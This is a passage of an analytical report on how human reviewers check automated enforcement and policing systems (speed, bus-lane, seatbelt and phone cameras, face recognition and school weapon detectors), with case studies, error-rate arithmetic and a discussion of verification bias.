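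### Wrong data: England's motorway cameras

Some English motorways have electronic signs that change the speed limit with the traffic, and cameras that enforce the displayed limit. The cameras measure speed and have no AI filter, but as with phone and seatbelt cameras, a person decides what happens next. The government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, says the police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute.

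National Highways, the government company that runs the motorways, began upgrading these cameras in 2019. *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas*, Primary Ignition's summary of the independent review that the government published in November 2026, reports that after the upgrade some cameras did not register rapid changes to the limit on the signs. As a result, according to Lightwood's ministerial statement of December 2025, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, some drivers did not have enough time to respond to a new limit, and the cameras recorded others as speeding when the limit had already changed.

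Suppose a sign changes from 40 to 60 miles per hour, but the camera still applies the old limit. If a driver speeds up to 58, the camera records a speeding offence. The photograph is sharp, the number plate is correct and the measured speed is accurate. A police reviewer could not find the mistake from this record, because nothing in it shows what the sign displayed.

From 2021 to 2025, 154 cameras made about 2,650 of these erroneous activations, or about one in 2,260 of the roughly 6 million activations on the affected cameras. Not all of the errors led to a penalty. A driver accused of speeding on the M5 exposed the fault with dashcam footage that showed the mismatch. Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways on 25 January 2025. Westall wrote that without the footage, the problem might have stayed undetected.

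The footage helped because it was a separate record of the sign. National Highways probably had similar evidence already, since it later counted the erroneous activations back to 2021. The review, as quoted by Ames (2026) in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, lists "limited use of data and evidence" among the reasons for the slow response. Automatically comparing the sign and camera records could have revealed the fault years earlier, without anyone looking at a photograph.

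The fault may also have let speeding drivers escape, none of whom would have complained. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* reports a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between the signs and the cameras, which could have protected drivers who were still speeding soon after a limit dropped.

In November 2026, the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, a status that makes it easier to use a device's data in court as evidence of fact. Joint testing by National Highways and the Home Office had found a second potential fault from the same upgrade before any driver had to prove it. National Highways estimated that the conditions needed to trigger it had at most a 0.1 per cent chance of arising, and the government knew of no real case it had affected. The Home Office nevertheless concluded that nobody could resolve the problems to its satisfaction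 in a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026).

### Wrong rule: bus lanes in New York and demerit points in Queensland

In New York, cameras on the windscreens of public buses detect vehicles blocking bus lanes. Two wrong settings led to about 3,800 mistaken tickets on the M79 and Bx35 routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. The software did not include the legal parking zones that interrupt the bus lane on the M79 route, so more than 870 of the tickets went to legally parked vehicles. It also issued fines while both routes were in a warning period, when even drivers who had blocked the lane should have received only a warning.

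Strictly speaking, only about 870 of the notices were wrongful. The other 2,900 or so drivers had broken the rule, but during a warning period, when they should not have been fined. A reviewer could not have seen this second mistake in a photograph, because a car blocking a bus lane looks the same during the warning period as it does after fines begin.

The parking mistake was easier to see. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the picture on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. The city's transport department says that a person reviews every ticket from its automated cameras, which issue more than 40,000 a day. At five seconds per ticket, the reviews would take about 56 hours of work a day. The department declined to say how many reviewers it has or how they missed the errors. The reviewers may have worked too fast, or they may have checked only that the vehicle and number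 plate were clear, without looking up the parking rules for that stretch of kerb.

*Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (OPB, 2025) reports that Hayden AI, which supplied the cameras, blamed a "configuration issue" and said the problems had nothing to do with the AI. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who were ticketed, and it makes the review process look worse. A wrong setting repeats the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs. George Han, who parked legally on East 79th Street, received about ten tickets. All ten look correct to a reviewer who doesn't know the parking rule, and a second reviewer who doesn't know it will approve them too.

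One person checking the date fines were due to start could have prevented all 3,800 tickets, while reviewing the pictures one at a time could have caught at most the 870. A transit agency in Alameda, California, made similar mistakes when it sent $110 tickets to some drivers who had parked legally, away from a bus stop. Rutgers CUPR's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* notes that this agency, too, said its staff reviewed the tickets.

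Queensland drivers can receive double demerit points for a second seatbelt offence within a year. For passenger offences, doubling should apply only when the passenger is under 16 and a police officer records the offence at the roadside, according to Somerset Sentinel's *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* (2023). From 1 November 2021 to 31 August 2023, however, the system wrongly doubled the points of 1,842 drivers when one of the offences was a camera-detected missing or misplaced passenger belt, the transport minister told parliament in *Camera Detected Offence Program* (Bailey, 2023). Pedestrian.TV reported that the system had treated every passenger as under 16, which would fit the under-16 rule, although the minister called the error only a "design fault".

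The offences and the fines were correct and only the extra points were wrong, as InQld's *What a sorry bunch* (2023) makes clear. News coverage made the error sound like a failure of image recognition, and Information Age's headline, *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers*, is misleading. Even so, the error led the state to wrongly suspend 626 licences, according to AAP's *Camera glitch leaves drivers incorrectly suspended*. For many people, losing a licence is a much heavier penalty than a fine.

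Queensland's reviewers could have judged all of these pictures correctly and still not prevented any suspensions, because their job was to decide whether an offence had occurred, and points were applied afterwards. Bailey (2023) announced in *Urgent review commissioned into Camera Detected Offence Program* that the department had found the fault itself after 22 months, while analysing offences the system had issued. Drivers had probably not noticed it because they knew that a second offence could mean double points and had no reason to suspect that theirs was an exception.

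### Pictures that cannot settle the question

In Western Australia, Milly Bartlett received a $550 fine and eight demerit points for a seatbelt offence. She says she was wearing the belt correctly, but strong sunlight made it look white in the black-and-white picture, so it blended with her top. ABC News reported her case in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* (McArthur, 2026). In the Netherlands, a driver fined for using a phone said he had only been scratching his head.

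If a belt and a shirt are the same shade in the image, even an alert, careful reviewer cannot tell them apart, and more training or time would not help. Suppose 100 pictures look exactly alike, and 70 of the drivers are not wearing a belt. A reviewer who confirms them all produces 30 wrongful notices, and one who rejects them all lets 70 offenders go.

The reviewer can still choose the less harmful mistake. If a wrongful notice is ten times as bad as a missed offence, as assumed earlier, a reviewer should confirm a picture only if the probability of an offence is above about 91 per cent. The reviewer should therefore reject all 100 of those pictures. But a reviewer told to confirm anything that "looks like" an offence would confirm all of them.

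A colour picture or a second angle might settle some of these cases, and a few seconds of video would probably show that a hand near an ear was empty. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how the law treats any remaining doubt.

### The burden of proof in New South Wales

Normally, the prosecution must prove a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt, and a driver who says the object was a wallet doesn't have to prove it. The 2019 New South Wales bill would instead have required courts in camera cases to presume that a phone-shaped object was a phone unless the driver showed it was probably something else.

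The parliamentary committee that examined the bill objected to this reversal. Under any such rule, an innocent person can be left with no way to prove their innocence. In reply, the government pointed to drivers' own knowledge of what they were holding and to checks by reviewers and the courts.

Drivers probably know best whether they were holding a phone, if they remember. But by the time the notice arrives, a chocolate bar mistaken for a phone is gone. Phone records could show that nobody made a call at the time, but not that the phone was out of the driver's hand. A passenger, if there was one, could give evidence. The driver's own word might persuade a magistrate, although guilty drivers can say the same thing.

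Suppose 100 drivers contest fines based on equally ambiguous pictures, and 80 of them were holding phones. Under the ordinary rule, an 80 per cent probability is not proof beyond reasonable doubt, so if the picture is the only evidence, all 100 should win. Under the presumption, the 20 innocent drivers have to produce evidence. If five of them can, the court convicts 80 guilty drivers and 15 innocent ones. The presumption is then the better rule only if a wrongful fine is less than about five times as bad as a missed offence.

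The presumption matters most for doubtful pictures, because a clear picture of a phone would usually be enough to convict without it. The government's argument therefore depends on reviewers rejecting doubtful pictures before anyone is fined. Yet the presumption gives reviewers less reason to reject them, since the authority would no longer have to prove in court what the object was.

### When the authority blames the wrong person

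An overhead camera on the M1, a freeway in Brisbane, Queensland, photographed Hugo Burton's passenger with his seatbelt tucked under his arm. Burton, who was driving, received the fine. He represented himself in court in January 2026 and argued that constantly checking his passenger's belt would have been impractical and possibly unsafe. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, dismissed the fine.

The camera correctly detected that the belt was under the passenger's arm, and nobody in the process misread the picture, although McArthur reports that the ruling raised concerns about the reliability of AI cameras. A photograph taken from above the road cannot show what a driver believed, and Burton won because the prosecution had not excluded the possibility that he "honestly and reasonably believed" his passenger was wearing the belt properly.

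The burden of proof lay on the prosecution, and that decided this case too. If Burton had needed to prove what he believed, he might still have won, but the lack of evidence in the photograph would have counted against him.

Magee said that the prosecution would "have some difficulty" with any case where the passenger's belt was still fastened. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but reviewers could apply a rule based on it. They can often see whether a misplaced belt is fastened, so an authority could tell them to send cases where it is for a warning instead of a fine. Without such a rule, each driver has to go to court to make the same argument. Burton said the prospect of going to court again made him not want to drive with a passenger.

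An offence can also be recorded against the wrong vehicle, as happened once in South Australia's trial of phone-detection cameras. This error is hard to catch in the first stage of review in New South Wales or Queensland, because the contractor's staff see a cropped picture without the number plate. Only the final reviewers can check that the person in the picture and the number plate belong to the same car, and they could miss the error if they look mainly at the driver's hands.

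An owner whose vehicle was wrongly identified would have a strong appeal, since the car in the photograph might be a different colour or model. But someone who lent their car to a friend must name the friend, which they can do only if they remember who was driving that day.

### Why the number of withdrawn fines is not the error rate

Western Australia issued almost 54,000 seatbelt notices from its new cameras between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026. It received about 3,400 requests for review and withdrew over 2,000 notices. The withdrawals equal about 4 per cent of the notices and about 60 per cent of the requests. Neither percentage is the cameras' error rate, although either could be reported as such.

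The 60 per cent figure covers only people who asked for a review. They were more likely than other drivers to have a good case, because someone who knows they weren't wearing a belt has less reason to ask. The review figures are therefore not evidence that 60 per cent of all the notices, or about 32,000, were wrong.

The 4 per cent figure is accurate only if everyone else was guilty. Some innocent people pay because a challenge takes too much time or because they cannot remember the journey. Others ask for a review and lose. Avinash Singh, a lawyer quoted by McArthur, said that departments turn down many legitimate requests and that drivers often need a magistrate to get a fair hearing. He may be right, although lawyers mostly meet people whose requests have failed. An official who reviews a picture like Bartlett's, with a white belt against a white top, may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

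Some notices are withdrawn for reasons other than error. In late February 2026, Western Australia's transport minister, Rita Saffioti, said people could appeal for "exceptional circumstances". A driver who committed the offence could therefore still have the notice withdrawn. Other withdrawals may have involved passengers who moved their seatbelts, where the picture was correct but the penalty seemed unfair.

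A better estimate needs three numbers that the totals do not contain. Let E be the number of notices withdrawn because of an error, a the share of wrongly fined people who ask for a review, and s the share of their requests that succeed. Then:

wrongful notices = E / (a × s)

The table shows how much the answer changes with different assumptions. It uses 54,000 notices and 2,000 withdrawals, and every other input is hypothetical.

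| Withdrawn because of an error (E) | Wrongly fined people who ask (a) | Their requests that succeed (s) | Wrongful notices | Share of all notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 80% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 80% | 6,250 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 80% | 12,500 | 23% |

The 2,000 withdrawals are consistent with anywhere from fewer than one wrongful notice in 100 to almost one in four. Western Australia could easily narrow this range by recording why it withdrew each notice, which would show how many of the withdrawals were for errors. To estimate how many wrongly fined people did not contest their notices, it would also have to check a sample of uncontested notices.

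The law also affects how many appeals succeed. In the New South Wales example, 20 of the 100 drivers were innocent. All 100 would win under the ordinary rule, but only five would under the presumption. Counting successful appeals as errors would therefore make the cameras look far more accurate under the presumption, although the pictures and the reviewers were the same.

### Who appeals, and against which errors

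The case of the English speed cameras suggests that few people contest a wrongful notice. The Independent's *How motorists can claim money back if wrongly caught speeding* reports that most of the affected drivers are thought to have taken speed awareness courses, while the number wrongly prosecuted for speeding or for failing to pay a fine is thought to be in the low double digits. Many of the drivers who took a course presumably believed that they had been speeding. Drivers pass many signs on a motorway and are unlikely to remember what a particular one displayed by the time a letter arrives.

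Anyone judging the cameras by successful appeals before January 2025 would have concluded that they made almost no errors of this kind. Judging them by the cancellations that followed would have led to an overestimate, because once the fault was known, the National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. According to Lightwood, forces had to cancel tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and drop thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. That is many times the 2,650 erroneous activations, so most of the cancelled cases were probably sound.

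An appeal can expose an error only if the driver notices it, can prove it and thinks the effort worthwhile. George Han knew he had parked legally and could point to the street signs. A driver holding a chocolate bar knows about the mistake but may be unable to prove it. The Queensland drivers with double points would have needed to know about an exception in the demerit rules to notice the error. Drivers whose offences the cameras missed never appeal, so a record of appeals contains no false negatives.

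The size of the penalty also affects how many people appeal. People will fight a suspension that could lose them their job, but may pay a small fine even when they are sure it is wrong. If a state doubled its seatbelt fine, appeals and withdrawals would probably both rise, even if the cameras made the same number of mistakes.

Appeals are more useful as a warning of faults than as a measure of how common they are. Ten tickets to one car on one block, or several complaints about the same camera, suggest a fault that has affected other people too. The authority should then check every notice that depended on the same setting, instead of just refunding those who complained.

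National Highways was slow to act on the police alert of 25 January 2025. It did not tell the Department for Transport about the M5 fault until 10 September, and it told ministers on 13 October that the problem was national. On 17 October, 265 days after the alert, it told its supplier to stop sending variable speed data to the police. If the cameras kept making mistakes at their average rate since 2021, they made roughly 400 more in those 265 days.

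## Police officers checking face recognition and weapon alerts

Police may stop or handcuff someone within minutes of an alert from a face recognition camera or a weapon detector, so any complaint comes after the harm, whereas a driver can contest a camera fine before paying it. The people who check these alerts often have less time than reviewers of traffic images, but police on the street can get evidence those reviewers can't, by asking the person who they are or looking for the weapon.

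### From a live alert to an identity check

A live face recognition system turns each passing face into numbers and scores how similar it is to each photograph on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When a score triggers an alert, officers see the image of the passing face and the watchlist photograph.

An operator then compares the pictures and decides whether they show the same person. Officers on the street find the person and decide whether to approach. Finally, they check the person's identity, usually with a document or mobile fingerprint scanner. The first two decisions rest mainly on how alike two faces look, while the identity check adds new evidence.

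Police also search stored photographs after a crime. They might take a still from a shop's CCTV and compare it with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures police took of people they detained. UK forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's software. The software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. A trained operator looks through them and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer.

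Without a threshold, a ranked search always puts someone at the top of the list, even if the offender's picture isn't in the database. The top candidate is then the innocent person whom the software scores as most similar to the offender. A live system, by contrast, should send no alert when no wanted person walks past. A ranked search also gives the operator an unusually hard comparison, because the software picks the closest lookalikes out of millions.

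### The Metropolitan Police trials

For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019, and sat with the operators in the control rooms. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to stop the person. Officers lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the alerts had identified eight of those stopped correctly and 14 incorrectly.

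So 19 per cent of the alerts were verifiably correct. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, called the system 81 per cent inaccurate and reported that the force had attacked the findings. The 81 per cent is an upper limit, because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the four people they lost.

The same counts give a rough measure of how well officers checked the alerts. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers accepted 14 out of 30 false alerts, or 47 per cent. If any of the rejected alerts were correct, or any of the lost people were wrong matches, officers accepted a larger share. The hypothetical reviewer in the worked example wrongly confirmed 2 per cent.

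This was partly because officers took time to start disagreeing with the software. At Stratford, they accepted all five analysed alerts, some immediately, and all five were wrong. No officer rejected an alert until the third deployment. Officers had heard at briefings that human judgement was critical, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. In Soho and Romford, where officers rejected some alerts, eight of the 17 people they stopped were correct matches, although the watchlists and locations had also changed.

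A stop is less serious than a fine, and an identity check can clear the person quickly, so a lower standard of proof may be reasonable. But Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene". At Romford, when officers in the van disagreed about a match, it became the practice to stop the person.

Handheld devices strengthened that presumption. The force had intended them partly as a second check, with officers on the street comparing the pictures with the person in front of them. But the devices received each alert at the same time as the control room, and also displayed matches below the threshold. Street officers never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled decisions not to. The check was meant to require two confirmations, but in practice one was enough. In the earlier comparison of review rules, requiring only one confirmation doubled wrongful notices.

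At the second Romford deployment, street officers made the final decision to stop five people, two of whom were wanted. The control room had rejected the match for one of those two, so the officers' decisions corrected a false negative as well as causing false positives.

A higher threshold would have prevented more of the wrong stops than this second check did. The system sent alerts at scores of 0.55 and above. Fussey and Murray list the scores for Soho and Romford, where police stopped 17 people. Seven of them had scores of at least 0.60, and six of those were the right person. By this count, a threshold of 0.60 would have avoided eight of the nine wrong stops but also lost two of the eight correct ones.

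The software correctly matched one person at Romford to the watchlist, but the watchlist was out of date and the courts had already dealt with the case. Because the match was correct, no threshold would have helped.

### False alerts per face and per alert

The Metropolitan Police now uses a face recognition threshold of 0.6. The evidence for that setting comes from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), a test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At 0.6, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the software recognised 89 per cent of the watchlist members who passed and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 other passers-by. Differences by race, age and gender were not statistically significant at 0.6 or above, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, noted when it welcomed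 the study. At lower settings, the software wrongly flagged black people more often than others.

In 2024–25 the force's cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The alerts led to 962 arrests. The force puts its false alert rate at 0.0003 per cent, based on more than three million faces. It gave a later annual figure of 12 false alerts, again from more than three million faces, in *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* (2026).

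Critics and police can quote very different error rates for the same system because the police divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while critics usually divide them by the number of alerts. The table compares the Metropolitan Police with a British Transport Police pilot at London stations, whose results appear in Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Both rates are calculated from the counts.

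| | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | British Transport Police pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | over 3 million | over 330,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face scanned | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.5% | 100% |

The two forces have the same error rate per face but opposite results per alert because the prevalence of watchlisted people differed. The Metropolitan Police's cameras correctly recognised someone on the watchlist about once in every 1,450 faces, while the station cameras recognised nobody. The transport police had only one alert, so they may just have been unlucky. A passer-by can use the error rate per face to judge the chance of a wrongful stop, but an officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

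According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, Metropolitan Police officers did not stop four of the people in the ten false alerts, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. They therefore acted on 60 per cent of the false alerts, no better than the 47 per cent or more in the trials. Ten cases are too few to show a trend, since the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. But wrong stops seem to have become rare because the software now sends few false alerts, not because officers became better at rejecting them. Officers have little reason to doubt an alert when more than 99 per cent are correct.

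The identity check worked in all six cases, but it can be unpleasant. The cameras also misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved black people. The force told BBC News (*'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*) that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. By a simple calculation, the imbalance would not be significant only if black people made up close to half of the faces scanned. If they made up a quarter, an imbalance this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times.

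These figures also leave out wanted people who walk past without an alert. Essex Police used different software, from Corsight, which recognised 89 per cent of watchlist members in a National Physical Laboratory test. When the force hired actors to walk past its cameras, the software recognised 50.7 per cent at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False matches were very rare in both tests, so a force that reported only its false alerts would have looked just as accurate whether it missed about a tenth of wanted people or about half.

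Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that Cambridge researchers found the Essex system significantly more likely to recognise black participants than others. The laboratory found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Essex Police had already paused deployments over accuracy and bias risks.

### The police database threshold

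In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The table shows how often the software returned the right person when the database contained another picture of the volunteer. It also shows how often the software returned anyone when the database had no such picture, in which case any candidate was a false match.

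| Threshold | Right person returned | Wrong person returned, all | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

False matches mostly put people in the database at risk, rather than those in the searched photographs, because they can become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. They tend to be of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the photograph. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, although the remaining ones are more unequal between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, the test produced no false matches.

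Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, obtained documents showing that the chiefs received the laboratory's results in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. According to the police inspectorate, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, both the increase and the reversal happened in November 2024.

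Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. Judging by the laboratory's table, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is large. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

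Nobody has published how many of the matches lost at the higher threshold were correct, so it is unclear whether the police missed real suspects because of the change. If the software worked as well on police images as it did in the laboratory, a threshold of 0.90 would have kept about 92 per cent of the correct matches, and no more than about 15 per cent of searches could have had a correct match to find. In that case, at least 73 per cent of the searches that returned candidates at the old threshold returned only innocent people.

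But police images are often much worse than the laboratory's. A blurred CCTV still may get a low score even against the right person, so the higher threshold probably removed correct matches as well as incorrect ones, and the inspectorate found that it reduced both. The police complaint was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't answer Fussey's objection, which was to ask whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

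The government's main defence was human review. The Home Office said that a trained user and an investigating officer were always required to assess each potential match, and that this reduced the risk of investigating the wrong person. That may be true, but the National Physical Laboratory tested only the software, explicitly excluding any correction by operators. For outcomes to be equal, reviewers would have to reject false matches of black women far more often than those of white women, and no published test shows that they do.

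In November 2026 the inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to, according to its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. A match is not evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it was or were unsure. In a Home Office survey of database users, nearly two-thirds could not remember any face recognition training in the past year.

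According to documents Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025. The inspectorate could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any. But the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, aged 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he says he has never visited. Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours. Officers might have cleared him without an arrest by asking where he had been on the day of the burglary.

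The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia and says the software has no significant bias at suitable settings. It originally expected to have the software running in 2026, but by November 2026 the date had moved to 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The old software therefore stays in use until then.

### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

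Most people recognise friends easily, even in poor photographs, and so may overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people's ability to make such comparisons, using a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw an applicant's photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database. They then decided whether any of the listed faces belonged to the applicant.

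Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60 per cent of the children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist examiners with extensive training and experience were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group, though they still made many mistakes. Years of routine practice evidently don't improve accuracy, perhaps because officers seldom find out which of their decisions were wrong.

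This matters for the Home Office's defence, because "trained" can mean a short course in using the software or years of specialist work.

The software's answer can also change whether a person sees two faces as a match. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The label moved their ratings towards that judgement. Its supposed source made no difference, although volunteers said they trusted people less than computers.

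In signal detection theory terms, the labels shifted the volunteers' criterion but not their sensitivity. An operator who receives an alert is in a similar position, since the alert is a "same person" label. Telling officers to look more carefully may therefore not remove the bias.

In *Trust in Automation and the Accuracy of Human–Algorithm Teams Performing One-to-One Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) showed 160 people pairs of faces, first without help and then with the decisions of a simulated system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Most people became more accurate with help, especially those who trusted automation more. But on average they remained less accurate than the system alone, because they overruled correct decisions or accepted wrong ones.

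Lower overall accuracy is not enough reason to remove the operator, because it counts a missed suspect and a wrongful stop equally. An operator who rejects many correct matches and a few false ones lowers overall accuracy but may still spare some innocent people. However, a second look at the same two faces is a weak safeguard, and police need another kind of evidence before they arrest anyone.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

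Police departments in the United States commonly describe a face recognition match as an investigative lead that officers must confirm before making an arrest. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025, identified at least eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. It also found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Eight is a minimum because many departments do not tell defendants that they used the software.

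Robert Williams was one of the eight. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours over the theft of watches from a shop. A search using a still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photograph. The state police analyst's report warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video.

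Several people had checked the match by then, but none had added independent evidence. The software selected Williams because he looked like the man in the video, and the analyst and the contractor agreed that he did. A line-up built around a software match will tend to confirm the match even when it is wrong, because the suspect was chosen for his resemblance. Williams's location on the day of the theft would have been independent evidence.

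A line-up can mislead a real eyewitness in the same way. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a line-up after a face recognition match. Nothing in the footage or the victim's account suggested that the woman involved was visibly pregnant. If an officer had visited Woodruff before seeking a warrant, they could have noticed the problem at once.

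Detroit's police chief, James White, blamed "poor investigative work" for Woodruff's arrest and said the software was not at fault. Officers could have prevented the arrest, but the departments had justified using fallible software by pointing to officers' checks, so poor investigation is a failure of that safeguard. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed not to arrest people based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up. The restriction on line-ups is the more important one, because the line-up had made the match look confirmed.

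Ten false alerts from live face recognition in London led to no wrongful arrests, partly because officers compare the person's identity with the watchlist entry, which usually exposes a wrong match. After a search of stored photographs, confirming someone's name doesn't show whether the match was right. When police detained Williams, his identity documents would only have confirmed that he was the man they meant to arrest.

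### Weapon alerts in schools

People have much less time to check alerts from software that looks for guns in security camera footage, because a delay of a minute could lead to deaths if the gun is real. Companies that sell these systems usually have their own staff look at each flagged image before alerting the school or the police.

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was holding an empty crisp packet, and software from Omnilert flagged him as possibly carrying a gun. Police arrived with weapons drawn, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no gun.

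Early coverage treated this as an error by the software, but people had three chances to correct it:

- Omnilert said that its own review team had looked at the image and verified it before passing it on. This team made the first human error.
- The school district's security staff then reviewed the alert and cancelled it, because they could see that there was no weapon. They made the right decision.
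- The principal had also received the alert and did not realise that the security staff had cancelled it. She contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.

The decisive failure was in the handover, after a reviewer had caught the mistake. As with the handheld devices at Romford, the alert reached someone who could act on it without waiting for the reviewers' decision. The later cancellation did not stop the police response. The officers who arrived had only a report of a person with a gun. They did not see the picture until later, and they could not safely check the report by walking up and asking.

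Omnilert said the system had worked as designed. That is arguably true of the software, which is supposed to flag uncertain images for people to judge. It is harder to accept for the whole process, which sent armed police to a boy whom the district's security staff had already cleared.

In December 2025 a different stage of human review failed at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida, when staff at ZeroEyes approved and sent a false weapon alert from the company's software. The software had flagged a student who was carrying a clarinet and wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress day. The school went into lockdown, as its procedure required, and police searched for a gunman before they found the student with the clarinet.

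ZeroEyes defended the decision by saying that its staff should send an alert when they are unsure. That policy assumes that failing to report a real gun is much worse than causing a false lockdown. If it is 100 times as bad, a reviewer should report any image with more than about a 1 per cent chance of showing a gun. Up to 99 in 100 such borderline alerts could then be false, even if every reviewer did the job perfectly.

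But the response can depend on how sure the reviewer is. A reviewer who is 2 per cent sure could ask the school to find the student on another camera or send an adult who knows the building to look, while one who is 90 per cent sure could call armed police immediately. The ratio of 100 to 1 also understates the harm of a false alert if officers arrive expecting a gunman, because they might shoot. In Baltimore County, holding the alert until the security staff had decided would have prevented the armed response, though it would have delayed any response by the time they took to look at the picture.

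## How to measure whether the pipeline is accurate

An authority can measure how often an AI filter misses offences only if someone checks a sample of the images it discarded. Camera programmes normally delete those images unseen, so the authority has to save the sample first. Counts of fines and appeals don't measure these false negatives, because both start with images that the filter passed on.

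### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, so they seldom learn which of the other patients were ill. A study that counts only patients who had a biopsy will make the scan look better at finding disease than it is, an error called verification bias. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for it when the decision to verify depends only on the test result and other recorded facts.

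Victoria's counts can illustrate the size of the distortion. From July 2023 to September 2025, its filter discarded the images of about 26.8 million vehicles. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 of those vehicles had an offence in it, the filter would have missed about 26,800 offences, compared with 188,493 infringements. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the infringements were all correct and covered every real offence among the flagged images.

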